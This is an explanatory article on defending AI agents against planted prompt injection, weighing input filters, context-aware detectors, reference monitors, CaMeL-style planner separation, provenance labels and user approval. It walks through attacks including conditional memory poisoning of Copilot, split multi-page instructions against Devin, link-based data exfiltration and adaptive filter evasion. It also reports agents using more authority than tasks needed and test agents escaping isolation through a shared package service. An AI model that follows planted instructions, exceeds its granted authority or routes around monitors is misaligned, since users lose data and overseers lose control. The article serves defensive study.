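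False alarms do less harm if no person has to read them. A sanitizer that removes one harmless sentence from 1% of pages may do little damage. A filter that stops the agent is more disruptive. At the same 1% rate, an agent that reads ten pages for a task would have about a 10% chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10).

A company could also use a fast classifier first and send only the flagged pages to a slower judge, which would then read about 10,000 pages instead of a million. If the judge had the same two rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 planted texts and only 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. The independence assumption is optimistic, because both are likely to wrongly flag a tutorial on prompt injection.

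Tests on a few hundred examples can't show that a filter has a false positive rate as low as 0.01%. Even zero false alarms on 30,000 harmless pages would barely establish it, because a filter whose true rate was 0.01% would still produce that result about 5% of the time (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Those pages would also have to resemble what the agent will read, or the filter could wrongly flag some other kind of text, as Prompt Guard 2 did with Wikipedia.

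## What does a filter at ingestion miss, and can better filters close the gap?

Filters miss some planted text because it differs from the examples in their training data, and better training might fix that. Other planted text gets through because its harm depends on something the filter can't check when it runs, such as a later request, a second page or the true price of a ticket.

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) argues that whether a sentence is an attack can depend on the user's request. An instruction to send the completed report to a certain address is just part of the text if the user wants a summary, but it is legitimate if the user has asked the agent to do what the document says.

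### Text that waits for a later request

The museum volunteer could have asked AI assistants to mention the stone frog only when someone books a guided tour. A filter that looks for instructions might still find this sentence. But some defences test what the agent does instead. MELON, for example, compares what the agent does on the user's real task with what it does when that task is masked. An action that appears in both runs probably comes from the page. The frog sentence would have no effect in the masked run, because nobody has asked for a tour, so MELON would not flag it.

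Chang, Nikolić and colleagues describe a demonstration of this kind against Microsoft 365 Copilot, with the text planted in an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarized the document at the user's request, then asked whether the summary was helpful. A positive or negative reply met the planted condition, and Copilot saved a malicious instruction to its memory. A check on the summary would have found nothing wrong.

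The later request may look harmless too, as it did in the delayed attacks that Li and colleagues tested. They also suggest that planted text can become harder to inspect once an agent has turned it into a skill, because skills may store information more abstractly.

### False facts and altered answers

A filter that looks for instructions will miss a false statement. If the volunteer changes the group price from £4 to £40, the page still contains an ordinary price. The filter would need the correct price for comparison, and a system that already had it would have little need to read the page. Corrupted facts were also the most successful kind of planted text in the delayed attacks.

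An attack can instruct the agent only to change a value in an answer the user asked for, such as the total in an invoice summary. The agent takes no unexpected action, so checking its tool calls won't reveal the attack. The instruction also concerns the same subject as the user's request, which makes it harder to distinguish from useful content.

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues tested whether this kind of rewriting helps attacks. They had a language model rewrite 40 attack cases from AgentDojo's office workspace. Each new version had to depend on a condition, stay on the user's subject, and change only the content of an answer or tool call. GPT-5.6 Luna then ran the original and rewritten cases.

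None of the original attacks succeeded, with or without a defence. Seven of the rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded against the undefended model, and three (7.5%) succeeded against each of two input filters, a small classifier and PromptArmor. The agent completed only 40% of the users' tasks with the classifier, compared with 90% with PromptArmor. Eight rewritten attacks succeeded against MELON, which fits the argument that a masked task won't activate conditional text.

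With only 40 cases, the difference between seven successes and three could easily be chance. The researchers also chose Luna partly because it had resisted all the original attacks. They changed three properties at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. The experiment does show that a perfect score on a standard set of attacks can hide weaknesses to slightly different ones.

Existing tests don't cover every combination of these differences. The same researchers classified attacks by nine properties, each with two possible values, such as whether the text is conditional and whether it tries to change the agent's memory. This gives 144 possible pairs of values, 19 of which did not appear in any of nine benchmarks. Among the 36 pairs that combine the less common values of two properties, 15 were untested. A filter may therefore have a good published detection rate without having been tested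 on, for example, conditional text split into several pieces.

### Text divided among several sources

An attacker can also split an instruction across several inputs that each look harmless. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, gives the example of fragments placed in different sections of a CV that take effect when a screening agent reads them together. According to the survey, this makes the instruction much harder to detect in any one input.

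In a demonstration against Devin, a coding agent, one web page got the agent to share its files through a server on its own machine and to open a second page. The second page got it to expose that server to the internet. Developers do both things for ordinary reasons, so a filter that judged each page separately might allow both pages.

The number of page combinations to check grows quickly. An agent that reads 20 pages has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A filter could check everything in the context window at once, but it would have to find a few related sentences in a very long text. It would also miss any piece that the agent read in an earlier session and that is no longer in the window.

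Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) describe a similar problem, which they call a mosaic prompt, in *LLM Censorship*. A user asks a model for several permissible pieces of a harmful program in separate conversations, then puts them together. In an attack with planted text, the agent assembles the pieces, so the attacker needs no access to its conversations.

### Pages that change after the check

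A filter may check one version of a page while the agent uses another. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes how it affects agents that operate a browser. A pop-up or late-loading advert can move the buttons, so a click meant for one button lands on another. A price can also rise after the agent has checked it against a limit, while the page looks the same, so the agent buys something above that limit.

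The paper is about checks the agent makes, but a separate filter has the same weakness. The volunteer could leave the museum's page clean until the filter approved it, then add the frog sentence before the teacher's agent visited. The system can prevent this by saving the approved text and giving the agent that copy.

A saved copy of a page works well for reading, but an agent needs the live page to buy tickets. The system could check the page again just before the agent clicks, but ordinary pages change constantly as adverts and other third-party content load. A filter that treated every change as suspicious would interrupt a lot of harmless work.

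### Ordinary pages and missing requests

Nawal and colleagues found that an ordinary relevant page can weaken a model's refusals even when it contains no planted text. To test whether filters would stop such pages, they ran Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard model from Meta, on each page without the user's request. It flagged 18.8% of the pages that opposed a harmful behaviour and 39.4% of those that directly enabled it. About three quarters of the 1,498 pages passed.

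Many of these pages probably should have passed the filter. A fire-safety page about bomb threats, for example, is useful to most readers. It becomes dangerous when a model reads it while answering someone who wants to write a threat.

In a further test, the researchers gave the guard 577 harmful requests paired with relevant pages, half of them opposing and half enabling. They then kept the pages and replaced each harmful request with a neutral one to summarize the page:

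| What the guard read | Opposing pages flagged | Enabling pages flagged | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request only | 96.8% | 97.3% | 97.1% |
| Page only | 37.0% | 53.7% | 45.6% |
| Harmful request and page | 83.3% | 88.9% | 86.1% |
| Neutral request and page | 27.4% | 42.2% | 35.0% |

The guard also read 488 harmless trivia questions with their pages and flagged none of them. The exact percentages depend on the set-up. The page-only rates are higher here than in the earlier test, perhaps because the guard received the pages in a different format.

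The guard seems to have relied mostly on the request. It flagged more cases when given only the harmful request than when also given the page. Adding a page it classified as safe made it less likely to flag the request. Among requests it had flagged on their own, it flagged 99.6% of the pairs whose page it classified as unsafe, but only 78.2% of the pairs whose page it classified as safe.

This is a problem for systems that check a document when they add it to an index or save it to memory. At that point there is no request yet, or only a harmless one. The guard flagged 497 of the 577 pairs with the harmful request and 202 with the neutral one. At least 295 pairs, or 51%, would have passed the early check but failed a later one with the harmful request. A system that treats the early approval as permanent would miss them all.

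For refusal override, the system could catch most of the cases the filter misses by checking the user's request alone. Task hijacking is harder to catch because the request that triggers the planted text is usually harmless. The neutral row is the closer comparison for task hijacking, but 35.0% isn't a detection rate for planted commands, because the pages contained none and the researchers were using the guard to look for harmful content.

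Checking the finished answers reduced the share of harmful answers from 46.4% to 5.1% when models fetched a page, and from 24.6% to 3.6% when they had no page. But it also made the models considerably less useful, because the false positive rate was 21 to 25% with fetched pages, compared with 7 to 9% without them.

### Can any filter catch everything?

Attackers can also adjust their text until it passes a filter. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks bypassed 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most of them had reported success rates near zero.

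Glukhov and colleagues argue that no filter can correctly judge all text by its meaning, even in principle. Text can describe a computer program, and Rice's theorem shows that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is permissible. They acknowledge that the theorem assumes idealized computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones.

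Their other result does cover text of limited length, but they prove it only for text that a model writes, not for text that it reads. It assumes that the model can disguise its output in any reversible way the user specifies, and that the filter doesn't know which disguises the user can reverse. Under these assumptions, a filter meant to block every disguised version of a forbidden text must block all outputs or none. The result would be more relevant to a filter on outgoing messages if planted text got an agent to disguise private data before sending it to the attacker.

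Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a result about inputs in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the language model and can't inspect the model's weights while running. They also assume that harmless prompts are varied, and that some puzzles are quick to create but take at least a certain amount of computing time to solve. Cryptographers widely use assumptions like this last one, though nobody has proved them.

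Under these assumptions, there are language models for which some harmful prompts look the same as harmless ones to every such filter. If *d* is the filter's detection rate for those prompts and *f* is its false positive rate, then

*d* − *f* ≈ 0.

The filter is no better than chance at flagging the adversarial prompts. Ball and colleagues also show that for some models and some kinds of harm, no efficient filter can recognize harmful outputs, even one that runs longer than the model. They conclude that developers can't make a model safe using only filters outside it.

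The theorem shows only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that artificial-looking weaknesses have led to real attacks before, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Their argument is a good reason not to promise perfect filtering, but we can't estimate from it how often a filter will fail on the models that companies use now.

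A filter can be useful without judging every possible text correctly. It can reject encoded text or programs that it can't analyse, though this causes some false alarms. Virus scanners face the same theoretical limit on judging programs, but they are still useful because many attackers reuse known methods. Much of the planted text that researchers have found on the public web is also crude and repetitive.

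A filter can be worth using even if a determined attacker can always defeat it. In a made-up example, 980 of 1,000 planted texts copy familiar wording and 20 come from careful attackers. A filter that catches 95% of the copies and none of the careful texts still reduces the total from 1,000 to 69, though the 20 careful texts might do more damage than all the others combined.

A developer could also avoid the assumption about speed by using a filter as powerful as the agent's own model. Ball and colleagues object that such a filter would itself have to be trustworthy, and that a developer who had one might as well use it instead of the original model. For planted text, a developer could partly answer this objection by using a copy of the agent's model that has no access to email or payments as the filter. The copy might still misjudge the text, but planted instructions couldn't make it send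 emails or money.

### Giving the filter the user's request

One way to improve a filter is to let it compare each sentence with the user's request and the rest of the document. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) do this in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*. For each sentence *s*ⱼ in a document *s*, with user request *q*, their filter uses an embedding model φ to calculate

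**x**ⱼ = φ(*s*ⱼ) ‖ [φ(*q*, *s*) − φ(*q*, *s*₋ⱼ)]

The symbol ‖ joins two lists of numbers. The first list represents the sentence by itself. The second, in brackets, measures how much the embedding of the request and document changes when the sentence is present, because *s*₋ⱼ is the document without it. A small classifier uses the combined list of 2,048 numbers to decide whether to delete the sentence. On the museum's page, the bracketed part could help the classifier distinguish booking instructions that answer the teacher's question from an unrelated order about a frog.

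The researchers tested the filter with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, on three of AgentDojo's four settings and on AgentDyn, whose tasks depend on helpful outside instructions. They used AgentDojo's standard attacks and an adaptive attacker that revised its text over six rounds:

| Defence | AgentDojo: benign utility | AgentDojo: standard attacks | AgentDojo: adaptive attacks | AgentDyn: benign utility | AgentDyn: adaptive attacks |
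|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 59.6% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| DataFilter | 64.2% | 12.8% | 33.8% | 40.0% | 31.8% |
| PIGuard | 44.5% | 0.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| Context-aware filter | 57.6% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |

PIGuard and the context-aware filter both stopped every standard attack on AgentDojo, but PIGuard did much worse once the attacker adapted. On AgentDyn, the context-aware filter added only about 5% to the agent's running time, while DataFilter, which uses a language model to remove instructions, more than tripled it.

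On AgentDojo, leaving the user's request out of the calculation made little difference. On AgentDyn, it lowered benign utility from 36.7% to 28.3% and raised the success rate of standard attacks from 3.5% to 7.9%. Leaving out the surrounding text lowered utility further, to 16.7%, although slightly fewer attacks succeeded. Context therefore seems to help mainly by keeping the filter from deleting text the agent needs.

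Liu and colleagues then trained the filter on reworded attacks. When these had a weight of 1% in training, adaptive attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on AgentDojo and 6.5% on AgentDyn. At 5%, the rates fell to zero and 1.6%, but the agent completed only 3.3% of AgentDyn's tasks when it was not under attack. The best balance between security and usefulness varied across settings such as banking and software development.

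These results are promising but limited. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and an attacker with more than six rounds might do better. Two of the three researchers helped create the adaptive test. The filter learned from examples of malicious instructions, so it would probably miss a false price. It also deletes whole sentences, so an attacker could put an instruction in the same sentence as information the agent needs.

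### Checking again when the agent acts

A system could keep its check at ingestion and add a second one just before the agent uses the text. By then, the request that activates a conditional instruction has arrived, and the pieces of an instruction split across several pages may be in the same context window. The second check can also examine the current version of a page instead of the one approved earlier. It may still miss an attack, even with this added information.

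Showing the filter the agent's next action would also help. If the teacher asks for a comparison of museums and the agent prepares to email the class list to a stranger, the filter can detect that the teacher never asked for the email, even if it finds no suspicious wording. IntentGuard, a defence by Kang and colleagues that checks which instructions a model plans to follow, uses part of this idea.

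The filter needs the details of the action as well as the name of the tool. If the user asked the agent to pay a bill, a payment matches the request, but the account number may belong to the attacker. Comparing it with the number from a source the attacker doesn't control might reveal the change.

Repeated checks would also produce more false alarms, so a system could reserve the second check for actions that matter, such as payments and messages to new contacts.

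Even a filter that determined attackers can defeat may make many attacks unprofitable. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker must gain more than *c*/*p* from each success to make a profit. With a cost of $10, lowering *p* from 50% to 8% raises that amount from $20 to $125. A scheme that tricks agents into buying $3 licences might no longer be worthwhile. The increase would hardly deter an attacker who wants a company's secret keys, and further attempts cost very little when the attacker can copy the same text to more pages.

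Rechecking also makes long delays riskier for an attacker. A prompt tested against the filter used in March also has to get past the one used in October, unless the attacker controls a live page and keeps revising the prompt.

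## What limits the harm when a planted prompt gets through?

Some planted text will get past any filter, and some agents will follow it. Several designs therefore limit what the agent can do next.

Suppose the teacher asks her assistant to read three museums' web pages, compare them for a class trip, and email the comparison to a colleague. The assistant can also open her files, which include a list of the children's names and addresses. Someone has replaced the frog sentence on one of the pages with an instruction to send that list to an outside email address. Without further protection, the list stays private only if the model doesn't follow the instruction.

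### Why the check belongs outside the model

Li and Zhao define the problem in terms of authority. If *A* is the authority that the user granted and auth(*a*) is the authority that an action *a* uses, the action is acceptable only if

auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*

The teacher allowed one email to one colleague. A second email with the class list falls outside *A*, but nothing in the text of the email command shows this. Li and Zhao therefore want a separate program, called a reference monitor, to store *A* and compare every proposed action with it. The monitor can block the second email and allow the first, whereas a model that refuses usually abandons the whole task.

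They also argue for least privilege, giving an agent only the authority its task needs. Models don't keep to this on their own. In research that Li and Zhao cite, agents used only the authority they needed for under 15% of ordinary requests, with no attacker involved. One reason was that powerful tools were often easier to use because they required fewer details than narrow ones.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from eleven real attacks. It recommends treating the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program, which can request anything but gets only what the rules allow. For this to work, the monitor that enforces the rules must check every action, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the monitor.

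Someone also has to write down *A*, which may be the hardest part. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential can let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. The teacher typed one sentence, and the system has to translate it into exact permissions, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists as an open research problem.

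### Separating the planner from the reader

One way to avoid writing detailed permissions is to settle the agent's steps before it reads anything from outside. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built a system called CaMeL in 2025 that does this with two language models. The planner sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. The reader processes outside text but can't call tools. For the teacher's request, a simplified program might be:

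```
pages = fetch(museum_addresses)
table = reader("Compare prices and travel times", pages)
send_email(to=colleague, body=table)
```

The planted order to send the class list reaches the reader, which has no email account. At worst, the reader can return strange text, which then appears in the comparison. The planner never receives the order, so the program contains no step that opens the class list.

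*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity. Outside text can influence which branch of the program runs, if the planner wrote several, but it can't add a new step. The guarantee assumes that the request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and it doesn't cover the values that the program passes to its tools. If the teacher had asked the assistant to write to whatever contact address the page gave, the planter could have chosen the recipient. CaMeL can check such values against security policies, using its record of where each value came from, but the paper cites work showing that this record can omit a dependency when outside data determines which branch runs.

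AssetOpsBench is a set of industrial maintenance tasks that a lead agent divides among four others. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the agent discovered that it needed an extra step only after seeing some data, when the plan was already fixed.

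Common tests may understate this drawback. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) note that only 6 of the 97 tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark require the agent to change its plan or permissions. In real work, even a missing software package can make a fixed plan useless. The researchers propose letting the agent revise its plan if a second model approves each change. That model would see only a short structured description of the change, which leaves an attacker less room to influence it than a whole web page would.

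Agents that click and type on a screen are harder to protect, because the planner has to anticipate every pop-up without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that plans for such tasks averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for AgentDojo. They report that the protected agent retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance on 109 tasks, apparently the ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection. This figure counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With a single attempt, the figure is 28%.

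The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. If the teacher's assistant passes the comparison to a separate email agent, any planted order that the reader copied into the comparison becomes part of the email agent's instructions, and that agent's planner treats it as a request from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues produced this failure with GPT-5.2 and a database of job applicants. Every agent ran CaMeL, but the last one emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

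Their solution is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and to make the program reject any instruction that contains outside data. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with the separate channels. The separate channels lowered the task completion rate on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 percentage points.

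### Provenance labels

A provenance label follows a piece of data through the system and records how far to trust it and who may see it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual scheme, with one label for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and one for confidentiality (public or secret). When a program combines several inputs, the result takes the most restrictive label of each kind:

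label(output) = label(input₁) ⊔ label(input₂) ⊔ …

The symbol ⊔ means "the more restrictive of the two". A text based on the museum's page (untrusted, public) and the class list (trusted, secret) is therefore both untrusted and secret. A simple policy might forbid sending secret data to anyone the teacher hasn't approved. Under that policy, the agent can't email the class list to an unapproved recipient, even if the planted order completely controls the model.

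Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the company had added a system of this kind, called FIDES, to its Agent Framework for developers. The labels spread automatically through tool calls, and according to Microsoft's documentation, the program checks the policy before a sensitive tool runs. Microsoft also advises designers to assume that an attacker can trigger anything the agent could do for its user.

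The main difficulty is that labels spread too far. A language model mixes everything in its context window, so the only safe assumption is that each output depends on all of it. Once the teacher's assistant has opened both the museum's page and the class list, even an honest comparison counts as untrusted and secret, and the policy would stop the teacher from sending it to an unapproved colleague. Combining labels with a separate planner and reader helps, because the planner's context stays free of untrusted text. Developers can also allow exceptions, such as for documentation signed by a known company. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that a signature shows where a document came from but doesn't make it safe or correct.

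Labels are especially useful for memory. In an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, a planted instruction got into the app's saved memories. The app then sent all of the user's later conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text. If each memory kept the label of the page it came from, a policy could stop that memory from influencing sensitive actions months later. The label would have to stay attached whenever the agent summarized the memory or turned it into a skill.

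There is little evidence about how many tasks agents fail to complete because of labels. Foerster and colleagues tested a planner based on FIDES and a version based on CaMeL on 60 computer tasks. The FIDES planner completed 33.3% on the first attempt and used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. The CaMeL version completed 41.7% and used 1.88 times as many tokens. But the researchers had switched off the security policies in both systems, so these figures measure the effect of FIDES's step-by-step planning, not of its labels.

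The policies also need testing. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that a defence called CoDA kept adaptive attacks on AgentDojo at a 0% success rate, but the test gave CoDA an ideal policy for each task. This is good evidence that enforcement works once somebody has written the right rules, but not that a system could derive those rules from the teacher's sentence.

### The Rule of Two

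Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler rule that needs no tracking of individual values. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

The teacher's assistant has all three, so its designer has to restrict one. Without A, it reads only websites that the school already trusts, and the comparison may leave out a good museum. Without B, it can't open her files, so it can't leak the class list. Restricting B is the best choice here because the task doesn't require the list. Without C, it can email only known contacts unless the teacher approves the message.

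The rule prevents planted text from leading to stolen data, provided that the designer has classified the agent's abilities correctly. Meta says that the rule doesn't prevent less serious harm, such as misinformation in the answer. It gives no figures for completed tasks.

Memory carried between sessions can undermine the rule. Meta defines a new session as one that starts with a fresh context window. In a delayed attack, one session reads the planted page and a later one has access to private data and email. Each session seems to have only two of the properties, but together they complete the attack. To prevent this, the designer would have to treat memories that came from outside as untrustworthy input.

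Removing C is also hard, because even opening a web page sends information out. Willison describes how Anthropic's Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. The security researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet. Claude spelled out the user's name by following the links in order, and the site's owner could read it from the record of visits. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following links on pages it has fetched.

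In June 2026, OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode to ordinary ChatGPT users. It restricts outgoing network requests in a similar way. Willison welcomes it because the limits don't depend on a model's judgement. OpenAI acknowledges that planted text can still affect ChatGPT's answers in this mode.

### Asking the user

If an agent does need all three properties, the usual safeguard is to ask for the user's approval before each risky action. The teacher would see that the assistant is about to send a second email, with the class list attached, to an address she doesn't recognize. The request should show the actual recipient and attachment, because planted text could also influence how the model describes the email.

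Requiring approval works only if people read what they approve, and they often don't. Willison reports an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent, Claude Code, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic estimates that Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews each action, would have blocked 89% of those commands.

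The comparison favours Anthropic's own product, and testers may be less careful with a company's test project than with their own files. A teacher who gets one request a day would probably also do better than a programmer who gets one every few minutes. Still, a safeguard that stopped only about one dangerous command in seven shouldn't be the last one.

Automatic review has weaknesses too. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode in which Claude Code downloads an archive and inadvertently runs a malicious file from it. He says the attack works 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude detected the problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison concludes that agents exposed to attackers should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network.

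Fixed plans could make confirmation more useful. If the planner writes out every step in advance, the teacher can approve the whole plan once, before the agent reads any outside text. Xiang and colleagues also argue that some questions need a person's answer no matter how good the model is. For instance, if a user asks for a summary of "urgent" emails, only the user knows which ones count as urgent.

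### Does training the model still help?

Li and Zhao take their argument a step further and suggest that developers could remove defensive training from models once a monitor checks their actions. The results from Peters-Gill and colleagues make this hard to accept. They ran 949 attacks on each model:

| Model | Tasks completed, no attack or defence | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL in each agent |
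|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL and also completed the most tasks. Its training therefore seems to have made it safer without making it less useful, although the table can't show which part of the training was responsible. (Flash Lite's low attack rate probably means only that it fails at most tasks, including the attacker's.)

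In a public challenge, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 and get it to reveal a secret. About 6,000 attempts failed. Willison takes this as a sign that training has made attacks much harder, but he still wouldn't rely on that training where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

This caution is reasonable, since Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might succeed against GPT-5.5. CaMeL's guarantee holds however the planted text is worded, as long as its assumptions are met.

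Training and enforcement also complement each other, because a planted instruction does harm only if the model follows it and the monitor then allows the action. Better models also make strict designs more practical, since the strongest planners lost the fewest tasks under CaMeL.

Enforcement can also fail, especially if the agent is good at finding weaknesses. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests with some of the models' safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they had access to a shared service for downloading software packages, which they used to reach the internet and communicate with one another. The monitor has to cover indirect routes like this one too.

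### Harm in the answer itself

These designs do little about refusal override, because the harm is in the text of the answer. If planted text gets a model to explain how to make a poison, there may be no email or payment for a monitor to block. Li and Zhao accept that refusal is the right safeguard for this kind of harm, which is another reason to keep training models to refuse.

Separating the planner from the reader may help a little. The planner decides whether to accept a request before any outside text is in its context window, so a planted page can't weaken its refusal. The program can also restrict what the reader returns. If the reader may return only a number, it can't return instructions for making a poison. But many users want a written summary, and in that case the system also has to check the finished text. In the study by Nawal and colleagues, this kind of check caught most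 harmful answers but also flagged more than a fifth of the harmless ones.

A reader that may return only a number can still return the wrong one. If the museum's page gives the altered group price of £40, the reader returns that price and the fixed plan continues as normal. The price is correctly labelled as untrusted, but so is everything else in a comparison of web pages. The email goes to the right colleague, the teacher sees nothing odd when she approves it, and the price passes an output check because it looks ordinary. The class then goes to a different museum because of the false price.

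Comparing the price with another source helps only if the attacker doesn't control both sources. Foerster and colleagues tested a weaker comparison as a defence against fake cookie notices hidden in adverts. Their agent's plan already included a step for closing such notices, so it clicked the fake one and landed on the attacker's site without any new instruction. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped the attack for one type of advert, but failed for another type in which the attacker could also change the code. A second model couldn't reliably tell fake notices from real ones without flagging too many harmless pages.

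In the museum's case, the screenshot and the code would both show £40. The museum's booking system or last year's invoice would be a better check. If the prices differed, the assistant still wouldn't know which was right, so it should give the teacher both and say where each came from.
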